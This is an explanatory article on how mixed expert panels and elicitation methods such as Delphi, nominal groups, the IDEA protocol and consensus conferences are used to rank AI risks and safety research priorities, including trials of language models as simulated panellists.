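# How mixed expert panels are used to set AI risk priorities

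## What an expert panel can tell someone who must set AI risk priorities

An expert panel is a group of people who know a subject and answer the same questions about it, so that an organiser can combine their answers. The exercise is usually called elicitation when the organiser fixes the procedure beforehand, including the rule for combining answers. Panels on AI risk mostly rate lists of items, or candidates, which may be risks (such as fraud or cyberattacks), areas of research, or projects that someone could fund. Many of these panels are mixed, meaning that their members come from at least two of industry, government, academia and civil society.

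The people who want an expert panel's results have more work they could support or do than resources for it. A foundation with ten million dollars cannot fund every line of safety research. A regulator has a limited number of inspectors, and the safety team inside an AI company has a few weeks before a release to run some of the possible tests.

Three recent studies asked experts to assess lists of this kind. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate technical research areas, from a list of 105, by how much they matter and how far $10 million would advance them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, including how severe and how likely the harm from each would be. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) used interviews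 and a 14-person workshop to rank projects that would make AI systems more secure.

### Why anyone asks for opinions

A car insurer can count last year's crashes to get a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, and use it to set next year's premiums with little need for anyone's opinion. No such count exists for weapons of mass destruction built with an AI system's help. Some AI harms do leave records, such as the privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud that Saeri and colleagues say already hurt people every day. But the technology changes so quickly that an old count may cover systems nobody uses any more.

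Analysts faced the same gap long before AI. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, divided the material used in decisions into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and opinion, a broad middle area with some basis for belief but not enough for knowledge. He objected to the habit of treating everything short of knowledge as mere speculation. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explained that planners turn to experts when they must choose among courses of action and have no theory for predicting the results. An expert brings background knowledge and a trained sense of which parts of it are relevant. Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, had already argued that fields such as engineering, medicine and most of social science need tools made specifically for prediction, and they counted the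 systematic use of expert judgement among these tools.

A panel's estimates are still opinions, and Dalkey warned that any opinion has a reasonable chance of being false. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. This figure is the average of what their panel members believed, given the definitions they were shown, and Saeri and colleagues call it expert belief rather than a calibrated frequency.

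### Three questions that look like one

"What should come first?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one is a poor substitute for an answer to another.

How bad a risk is, and how likely, is a forecast. If the organiser names the event, the period and the size of the harm, time will eventually show whether the event happened. (One outcome still says little about whether 10% was the right probability, so checking takes many forecasts.)

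Judging where extra money or staff would help most requires a causal estimate. It compares a future with the extra resources to one without them, and only one of the two will happen, so panel members have to reason from similar past programmes or from an idea of how the work would reduce the harm. O'Brien and colleagues divided the judgement into two questions. For "importance", they asked whether solving a research area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For "tractability", they asked whether about ten million dollars over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area can do well on either question and badly on the other.

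Deciding what to do is partly a value judgement. It depends on the forecast and the causal estimate, and on whose losses count, how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a free government, and who should pay. Dalkey noted that most people saw no clear sense in which a value judgement could be accurate, and he proposed three weaker tests: individual answers should not be capricious, they should move together when members see what the others think, and two similar groups should reach similar results. A panel could pass all three and still reflect only the values of the kind of people on it, and a panel with different kinds of members might pass them with a different answer.

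Some questions that look purely factual also depend on values. Saeri and colleagues needed one severity scale for very different harms, so their top level covers more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, and intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation. Anyone who uses the scale accepts that these harms belong at the same level. The researchers concede that they may not, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million.

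Small changes in the question can also change the ranking. In the same study, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 when experts named the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by rated severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Experts may also worry about things the severity scale leaves out. Either way, a list of top concerns would mislead a regulator who wanted to know which risks were most severe.

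### Why the worst risk need not get the money

The international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The ranking orders forecasts, but allocating effort this way assumes that effort is equally effective against every risk. A hypothetical example with two risks and ten million dollars shows how this can go wrong.

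| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 1% | 50% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected deaths (chance × deaths) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance after spending $10 million | 0.99% | 40% |
| Expected deaths averted | 100 | 400 |

Risk A is five times worse than Risk B, but the money does four times as much good against B. The choice also depends on the size of the budget. If a hundred million dollars would halve the chance of A, it would avert 5,000 expected deaths, more than B would cause in total, so a funder with that much should choose A. A funder with the smaller sum would also choose A if they thought a million deaths in one disaster were much worse than a million separate deaths, say five times worse. That funder can't use a forecast to determine whether five is the right number.

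Real panels produce the same pattern. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems had the highest importance score, 46.89 on a scale from −10 to 100, but its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.18. A public hub of security guides and training materials scored 8.75 for importance and had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29. Cost-effectiveness here is importance divided by a figure for the effort needed and the number of groups already at work, so the hub ranks first because it needs relatively little effort and few groups are working on it. O'Brien and colleagues found eight research areas, including the protection of AI supply chains, that their respondents rated as highly important but not tractable with ten million dollars over two years. That gives a small funder a reason to look elsewhere, though a government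 with more money and time may have reason to start work on them.

Comparing a panel's forecasts under two scenarios does not give a reliable estimate of how much action would reduce a risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to forecast severity under business as usual, and again assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. In the second forecast, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 12%, about ten percentage points lower than in the first. The experts may have thought this risk was easy to reduce or that measures were already under way, or the figure may have fallen further because it started higher. The researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their design. The scenario also did not specify what the measures would cost, so the forecasts cannot show how much a given amount of spending would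 reduce the risk.

### Mean, median and standard deviation

Panel results usually arrive as averages of ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose six members rate a candidate's importance as follows:

1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5

The mean is the sum divided by the number of ratings: 24 / 6 = 4. The median is the middle rating once they are in order. With an even number of ratings there are two in the middle, here a 4 and a 5, and the median lies halfway between them at 4.5. The standard deviation measures how far the ratings spread around the mean. Take each rating's distance from 4, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

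√((9 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6) = √2 ≈ 1.41

(Many programs divide by five, one fewer than the number of ratings, instead of six, and would give a standard deviation of 1.55.) If the member who answered 1 changed to 3, the mean would rise to 4.33 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.75, but the median would not change. Using the median therefore protects a ranking from one extreme rating, but it also hides that rating, which may come from the only member who noticed a problem.

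The spread of ratings deserves as much attention as the average. If three members of a six-person panel rate a project 1 and three rate it 5, the mean and median are both 3, which nobody chose, and the standard deviation is 2, the highest possible on this scale by the first formula. If all six rate it 3, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero. Across the 68 projects that Gekker and colleagues' panel rated for importance, standard deviations ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89, so a project with a standard deviation of 2 would be unusually divisive.

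Averaging ratings also treats the steps of the scale as equal. The steps on Saeri and colleagues' scale are far from equal, since "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" harm runs up to a million deaths. Their highest mean severity, 3.49, therefore does not convert into a number of lives lost.

Dalkey set out a simple argument for combining numerical estimates. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group is. The error of the mean can never exceed the average of the individual errors, because guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low. If the truth is 100 and two people say 80 and 130, they are off by 25 on average, but their mean of 105 is off by only 5. If they say 120 and 130, nothing cancels, and the mean is off by 25, the same as their average error. Combining estimates removes scatter but not a mistake that everybody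 shares, and in Dalkey's own experiments the groups were off by more than scatter could explain.

### How structured elicitation began

Researchers developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. RAND's early studies dealt with the statistical treatment of individual predictions. By Dalkey's account, in 1953 he and his colleague Olaf Helmer began questioning the same experts repeatedly and giving them selected information from the group between rounds. The experts had to choose which industries an attacker would bomb and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven panel members were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems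 analyst and an electronics engineer. Brown reports that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start, and about 3 times the smallest after five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the work in a journal a decade later. The experiment showed that experts converge under this treatment, but not whether they converge on the right answer, because nobody could check the bomb estimate against a true figure.

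RAND's researchers developed the Delphi method to avoid the problems of committee discussion. Dalkey listed three. The person who talks most has the most influence, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of what people say serves their own interests or the group's and doesn't help solve the problem. Members also bend towards the majority. Brown added that people are reluctant to drop an opinion once they have voiced it in public. In Delphi, members answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The group's view is a statistic, such as the median, calculated from all the final answers, so each member's answer counts without anyone having to win an argument.

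Dalkey guessed that by 1969 organisations had completed, begun or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies. *Delphi Assessment* (1974), by Sackman, a critic at RAND, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and called for more rigorous questionnaire methods to replace it.

### The steps of an elicitation

Procedures differ in how often members answer and whether they ever meet, but the work runs in much the same order.

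1. The organiser writes down the decision that the result should serve, and whether it calls for a forecast, a causal estimate, a value judgement or some of each. This includes the period and, for a question about effort, the sum of money or amount of work.
2. The organiser chooses a procedure: a single survey, repeated anonymous rounds, a workshop or a combination.
3. Researchers draw up the list of candidates. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from published overviews and revised it with about 15 experts. Gekker and colleagues drew up about 60 projects after scoping interviews, let workshop members propose more, and then removed duplicates.
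4. They write the questions, describe each level of the scale and try everything out on a few people. O'Brien and colleagues reworded scales and item descriptions after their pilot.
5. The organiser selects and invites members, tells them who will see their answers, and asks what they stand to gain from the result.
6. Each member rates the candidates alone, preferably with reasons, and skips those outside his or her knowledge.
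7. Members see or discuss the group's answers and, if the procedure allows it, revise their own.
8. The organiser combines the ratings by a rule set beforehand, which also settles what happens to candidates with too few answers. O'Brien and colleagues left out of their analysis any area with two or fewer ratings on either question.
9. The organiser tests how far the order depends on particular members, questions or formulas, and publishes the ranking together with the spread of opinion behind it.

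## Choosing a procedure

Procedures for questioning an expert panel differ mainly in how much members learn about one another's views before they give their final scores. This affects how long the exercise takes, how many people can join and what it produces. Researchers use "Delphi" and "nominal group" for quite different arrangements, so anyone reading a panel's results needs to check what members saw and when they scored rather than rely on the name.

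### Procedures that end in scores or arguments

In a one-round survey, members rate each item once, without seeing one another's answers, and may add comments. O'Brien and colleagues used this method. A survey is quick, it can include hundreds of people, and members can't sway one another. But members who misread an item never find out. If one expert rates "AI for cyber defence" 1 and another rates it 5, they may disagree about its value, or they may have had different projects in mind.

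A Delphi study starts the same way but adds more anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the organiser sends members a summary, which usually gives the median, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and members' reasons. The organiser stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the answers settle, and then has the last round's ratings, their spread and a written record of reasons. Because members never talk to each other, they learn one another's reasons only through the summary, so a careless summary can mislead the whole panel.

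Delphi is also slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a three-round study at three to four months, and experts drop out along the way. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) cites losses above 90% in some studies. Dropouts can make it look as if the panel has changed its mind. Suppose five members rate a project 5 and five rate it 2, so the median is 3.5. If three of the members who rated it 2 leave before the next round and nobody changes their answer, the median rises to 5. Organisers can guard against this by comparing rounds only for the people who answered both.

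In the nominal group technique, which Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed around 1971, a small group meets in one room. Each member first lists ideas in silence. The facilitator then holds a "round-robin", taking one idea from each person in turn and writing it where everyone can see it, until nobody has anything to add. The group discusses each item, mainly to make sure everyone understands it. Finally, members vote in private, often by ranking their five favourite items, and the facilitator adds up the points. Members therefore hear one another's ideas and arguments but vote only once, without seeing how the others vote. In a few hours the group produces both a list of candidates and an order of preference, which suits an organiser who has no list yet. The technique is impractical for a long list because the group discusses every item. At five minutes each, the 105 research areas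 in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would take almost nine hours.

The IDEA protocol takes its name from the words investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Members first study the question alone and give a private estimate. For an uncertain quantity, they usually give a lowest plausible value, then a highest, then a best guess, so that they consider the extremes first. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group meets in person or online to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. Members don't have to agree. They then estimate again in private, and the organiser combines the second estimates into a number with a range around it, sometimes giving more weight to members who did well on test questions.

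Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, followed much the same sequence and called it a modified Delphi. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in one model of an AI-assisted attack, discussed the points of contention with a facilitator and estimated again. Their answers varied much more on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities.

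Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions on which informed people are likely to keep disagreeing. The organiser recruits advocates of opposing positions and adds any options they have neglected. Members anonymously rate each option, typically for desirability and feasibility, and rate the arguments for and against it. The organiser then identifies the options that split the panel and uses the later rounds to ask each side for its reasons. Members see the split and the arguments, and may revise their ratings. The organiser ends up with a set of options, the best case for and against each, and some idea of whether the two sides differ over facts or values. A minister choosing between licensing AI developers and making them liable for damage could use this more easily than an average rating of 3.1 for both options. The method is little help to a funder who has to rank forty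 grant applications.

### What experiments have found

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies of whether Delphi works. Delphi did better than "statistical groups", whose members answer separately and never interact, much as in a one-round survey, in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large Delphi's advantage was, and the results are hard to generalise because the laboratory versions of Delphi differed in important ways from the original procedure.

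*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) narrowed the comparison with meetings to studies that measured accuracy on numerical questions, which cut Delphi's lead to three to one, still with two ties. In their own experiment, Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and gave 11 groups to each method. The face-to-face groups met and talked. The "nominal groups" estimated alone, talked and estimated again, with no silent listing or vote, so they were closer to the IDEA protocol than to the full nominal group technique. The Delphi groups answered two rounds on separate computers. In the prediction markets, members traded contracts that would pay out the true answer, and the last price served as the group's estimate.

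Each group had an hour to answer ten almanac questions. One question was what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1% in 1900.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Questions with significantly smaller error than meetings | Questions with significantly larger error than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
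| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but with only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of a point or so. All three structured methods beat the members' own first estimates, as combining estimates usually helps. The plain average of those first estimates, which an organiser could have got from a one-round survey, was harder to beat. Over the ten questions, only Delphi did so by a statistically significant margin, and the gain was modest.

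The methods differed more clearly in how members rated them. Nominal groups got the best ratings on seven of eight measures, including cooperation and satisfaction. Delphi members reported the most disagreement, yet they had the most confidence in their group's answers. Prediction markets came last on six measures, and members found them the hardest to use. An organiser who wants experts to accept the result or return next year therefore has some reason to let them talk to each other.

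A prediction market needs an outcome that settles the bets, and no event will settle whether research on interpretability mattered more than research on AI control. Delphi doesn't need such an outcome, and Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) consider it suitable for nearly any forecasting, estimation or decision problem. Prediction markets may do better on other questions, and *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which they matched Delphi on long-term forecasts.

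### How far this carries over to priorities

The experimenters could measure error because they knew the correct answers. A list of AI research priorities has no answer key, so these results cannot show that any procedure produces better priorities. Graefe and Armstrong are also cautious about their results, because their students mostly drew on the same general knowledge and had no hierarchy among them. They expected structured procedures to help more when members know different things, and meetings to do worse when there is a hierarchy or when values and emotions are involved, but the experiment did not test these expectations. Differences in knowledge and status are common on a mixed panel, where a company engineer and a regulator know different things and a young academic may be sitting opposite a possible funder.

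The findings apply best to forecasts. A question such as "What will losses from AI-enabled fraud be in 2030?" resembles an almanac question whose answer is not yet known, although experts are far less certain about it than students are about the age of the population. The effect of extra money on a research area also has a true value in principle, and sharing evidence could bring members' estimates closer to it, although nobody can check whether it did.

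Value judgements have no error to reduce. If members move closer together in a second round, they may have heard a good argument, or some may have given in to the majority, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which happened. It therefore makes sense to ask for value judgements separately from estimates and to keep the first-round answers, though this advice is based on reasoning, not experiments. Otherwise, an organiser who wants a ranking should choose a procedure based on the output needed and the practical limits, because the measured differences in accuracy are small and come from other kinds of question.

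### Conferences that draft an agreed text

Many groups set priorities by inviting experts to a conference and publishing a text that most participants can accept, without scoring anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. A planning committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft from about a dozen earlier lists of research priorities and the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 33 governments. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text several times to capture "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

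A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The drafters followed the same method, with a steering committee of 14. They added societal resilience as a fourth main area, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because incidents had grown over the year. Societal resilience means preparing for AI failures and misuse that are not prevented. The drafters also sorted the priorities under seven policy headings, from cyber misuse to loss of control.

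Neither document's account of the process mentions a vote or a rating. The 2026 text refers to a "high level of expert agreement", but readers can't tell whether nearly all participants supported an item or half of them simply didn't object. Drafting by comment may also make lists longer, because participants have good reason to ask for their own field if it is missing, and few will take the time to object to one more bullet point. Under biological and chemical security, the 2026 text calls for studies of how much AI helps attackers, filters for training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and screening of DNA orders. It doesn't rank them, so it is little help to a funder who can afford only one.

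An agreed text has advantages over a table of scores. It can explain what is holding back progress. On child safety, for instance, the 2026 edition describes the science as fairly mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt shared standards. A rating from 1 to 5 would not convey this. Rivals can also support an agreed text in public. The 2026 contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and some of them might have hesitated to join an exercise that recorded whose research each of them thought was unimportant.

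The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, left even more to the writers. Their Forum on Cyber Resilience held a two-day meeting on AI security in April 2026 at the request of the National Science Foundation, a major research funder. According to the agenda, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), five of the seven sessions paired a panel of speakers with a discussion open to the audience. The last session gave 50 minutes to the moderators' takeaways and a general discussion of research priorities, and the agenda lists no vote. A small group of authors will write an issue paper, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, drawing only in part on the meeting. Its priorities will therefore be the authors' judgement, informed by what they heard. That may be a sound way to write a research agenda, but it does not measure what the participants thought.

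### Language models as panel members and assistants

Because a Delphi study takes months, researchers have tried using large language models for some of the work. Some ask models to answer as if they were experts, and others use them to summarise comments or redraft statements for human panels. In each case, it matters what the researchers checked the models' work against.

Lorenz and Fritz carried out the most thorough of these tests. Their panels consisted of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the same model under different instructions. The first test used three sets of hacking tasks, or benchmarks. Each panel saw how often various AI agents succeeded on a benchmark and predicted a result that the researchers had held back. The predictions of the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true success rates at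 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and their average errors were about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the models had been using relevant knowledge and not just patterns in the numbers. This test had only one round, so it doesn't show whether Delphi feedback helps a simulated panel.

The second test compared simulated panels with human ones. The human estimates came from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with the help of AI models of various abilities. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by 5 percentage points on average, and the panel simulated with Claude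 Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A simulated panel can therefore match one group of experts closely and still be far from another, so a close match is weak evidence of accuracy.

Simulated experts matched human experts less closely on open-ended quantities than on probabilities. Barrett and colleagues ran simulated experts beside nine human ones and found close agreement on probabilities, but the models often gave lower estimates of quantities and were less uncertain than the humans. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels gave median estimates of about 65 millimetres for how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human figure of 120.

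Simulated experts with different job titles also give similar answers when they run on the same model. In Lorenz and Fritz's comparison with Barrett and colleagues' study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Five personas on one model therefore provide something close to a single opinion. An organiser who wants variety should use several models, and should not treat a narrow final spread as a sign of certainty.

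The same problem affects *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026), which put 180 questions about the future of pathology to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3, five times each at every setting, and compared the answers with those of 24 human experts. The models reached consensus on more questions than the humans, who did so on 78.3%. But five runs of one model tend to agree whether or not the model is right. Many of the questions also concerned 2030, so the human answers were unchecked forecasts too.

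Speed and Metwally tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro while working at Google and found that it reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published expert consensus documents on health. They told the model to use only sources from before each panel met or published, but it could still have learned the conclusions in training. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes uncertainty about what a model has already learned as a fundamental problem for this kind of work. In a new comparison with six clinicians on 20 statements about insomnia, the model's answers matched the direction of the experts' view 95% of the time, but its reasons lacked their practical experience.

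Giving models the clerical work is less ambitious and probably safer. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 50 panellists rated 28 statements about RNA medicines, with consensus set at 75% agreement. The researchers randomly split the panellists into two groups. Human reviewers rewrote the statements that missed consensus in one group, and a system of language models rewrote those in the other, with two people checking its work. By the second round, 6 of the 8 statements rewritten by people had reached consensus (75%), as had 11 of the 15 rewritten by the models (73%). The trial was small, and it measured agreement with the new wording, not whether the statements were true. A rewrite can win agreement by removing the contentious part. The trial also did not measure the time or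 cost of either method.

*Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* reports how much time a model saved, though in health services research rather than a Delphi study. Two researchers each wrote one summary with a model's help and one without. The summaries were of similar quality, and using the model cut one researcher's time by 30% and the other's by 55%.

None of these tests checked a model's ratings of AI research priorities, and it is hard to see what those ratings could be checked against. A simulated engineer from an AI company has no inside knowledge of that company, so it cannot replace an industry member on a panel. Models can still help before the experts arrive, because a trial run with simulated experts can expose ambiguous questions. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, the simulated panels gave oddly low answers to a question about ransom payments. The briefing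 said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about those who pay, but most of the simulated experts had started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Clearer wording removed most of the gap with the human panel.

### Matching the procedure to the job

An organiser can combine procedures, for example a nominal group to draw up a list, a survey to rate it and the IDEA protocol to estimate the few probabilities that matter most. In the table below, the figure of two to six months for a Delphi study comes from Nello and colleagues, and the other times and sizes are rules of thumb. The last column assumes that the organiser can keep the raw answers private.

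| Procedure | Best use | Usual time | Panel size | Sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round survey | Rating a long list that is already settled | Two to six weeks | 30 to several hundred | Poor fit, because many people see the questions |
| Delphi | Forecasts and ratings where members can learn from one another's reasons | Two to six months | 15 to several hundred | Comments circulate in writing, so members should leave out secrets |
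| Nominal group | Drawing up and ranking a short list | Half a day, plus preparation | 5 to 12 per group | Possible in a closed room if everyone there may hear it |
| IDEA protocol | Estimating a few probabilities or quantities | Two to eight weeks | 5 to 12 per group | Possible if the discussion takes place in a closed meeting |
| Policy Delphi | Setting out opposing options before a decision | Two to six months | 10 to 50 | Suits unpopular opinions, but not technical secrets |
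| Drafting conference | A public agenda that many institutions can support | Several months around a short meeting | 50 or more | Public material only |
| Simulated panel | Testing questions before experts see them | Hours to days | Several different models | Only what the organiser may share with the model's provider |

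## Asking which research areas matter most

Lists of research areas to rank are long, and no single expert knows every area on them. O'Brien and colleagues describe their survey as the first to quantify expert priorities across technical research on AI reliability and security. Health researchers have done similar work for longer, mostly with the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Rudan (2025), who invented the method, says in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* that within ten years it became the most widely used way to set health research priorities.

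### Building the list

O'Brien and colleagues based their initial list of research areas mainly on a 2024 review of open problems in making language models safe. They kept an area only if it was technical and dealt with a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the computers it runs on. This left 105 areas in 20 categories and excluded research on regulation or on how people use AI. The panel could only rank areas on the list, so funders can't judge the value of governance research from its absence at the top of the ranking.

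CHNRI organisers ask experts to propose research ideas. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, they asked 348 people for three to five ideas each, and 74 replied. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 exercises, in which more than 3,000 experts sent in about 10,000 ideas. Slightly more than half were redundant, and the organisers cut the lists to an average of 86 ideas per exercise. An open call catches ideas that the organisers would have missed. But a few people then decide which ideas to merge and how to phrase them, and Rudan and colleagues warn that this can bias the scores.

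O'Brien and colleagues also asked what was missing from the list, but only after respondents had rated it. Respondents named 16 more research directions, which therefore went unrated. It would be better to collect additions and finalize the list before anyone rates it.

Candidates should also be of similar size. Rudan (2016), an earlier paper in the same series, distinguishes research avenues (whole fields) from research options (programmes of about five years) and research questions (which one paper could answer). O'Brien and colleagues' list mixes sizes. "Explainability" covers every method for finding out why a model produced an output, while "iterated distillation and amplification" is one proposed way of using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones. Solving a whole field will nearly always prevent more harm than perfecting one technique, but ten million dollars buys more progress on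 the technique.

Overlap between areas causes a different problem. Two of the 105 areas deal with poisoned training data, which someone has tampered with to corrupt a model. One is listed under robustness and the other under cybersecurity, and they ranked 36th and 52nd. A funder interested in poisoned data has no good way to choose between the two rankings. Splitting a topic finely also gives it more chances to appear near the top. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and that number would be smaller if the list had combined some of them.

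### Wording the criteria

Survey respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each research area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), or said they didn't know. The first statement, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or an economic impact of more than $10 billion. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

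The figures help respondents interpret the question in the same way. Without them, one person might have human extinction in mind and another a biased hiring tool. But the figures also make some harms more likely to count as severe than others. For example, a small loss of privacy for each of millions of people counts as severe only if somebody can estimate its cost at more than $10 billion.

Respondents can still interpret "significantly" differently, and an agreement scale mixes the size of an effect with confidence in it. One person may answer "agree" because they are certain of a small reduction in risk, and another because they think a large one is fairly likely. An organiser could avoid this by asking what share of the harm a solution would prevent, with answers such as "under 1%", "1 to 10%" and "over 10%".

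The importance statement also takes for granted that researchers succeed and that AI companies use the result. The tractability statement covers progress in research but not its use, so a brilliant safeguard that no company would pay for could score well on both. CHNRI's standard criteria divide the path from research to benefit into separate questions:

1. Can researchers answer the question ethically?
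2. Could the new knowledge lead to an effective treatment or programme?
3. Could health services deliver it, and would people accept it?
4. Could it substantially reduce the burden of disease?
5. Would it reach the most vulnerable groups?

Scorers answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and leave a blank if they don't know enough. If six of ten scorers say yes, two are undecided, one says no and one leaves a blank, the idea scores (6 + 1) / 9, or 78%, on that criterion. Its overall score is the average over the five criteria. The third question would be a useful addition to an AI survey if reworded to ask whether developers would adopt the result. But yes-or-no answers don't show how large people expect an effect to be. An idea scores 100% on the fourth question whether everyone thinks it would just qualify as a substantial reduction or everyone thinks it would end the disease.

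CHNRI organisers also tell scorers the context beforehand, including the time scale and how much risk the funder will accept. The AI survey included a time scale but not a level of acceptable risk. A foundation that accepts nine failed projects for one success needs a different ranking from an agency that must show results every year.

### What the survey found

O'Brien and colleagues picked example papers for each research area, then invited 515 researchers, starting with those papers' first authors. The survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025, and 53 people, about 10%, rated at least one area. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know well. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area.

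The researchers multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get its "promise", which has a maximum of 25. The table shows the top six areas, followed by nine that averaged at least 4 for importance but scored much lower for tractability. These nine have the largest gaps between the two scores of any areas that important. The survey's table lists nine such areas, but its summary mentions eight. The number of ratings is in brackets.

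| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
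| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 12 | Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 23 | Protected hardware for running models | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| 31 | Protecting model weights, the numbers a trained model consists of | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
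| 39 | Drawing out what a model knows but does not report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 41 | Supply-chain security | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 52 | Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 12.00 |
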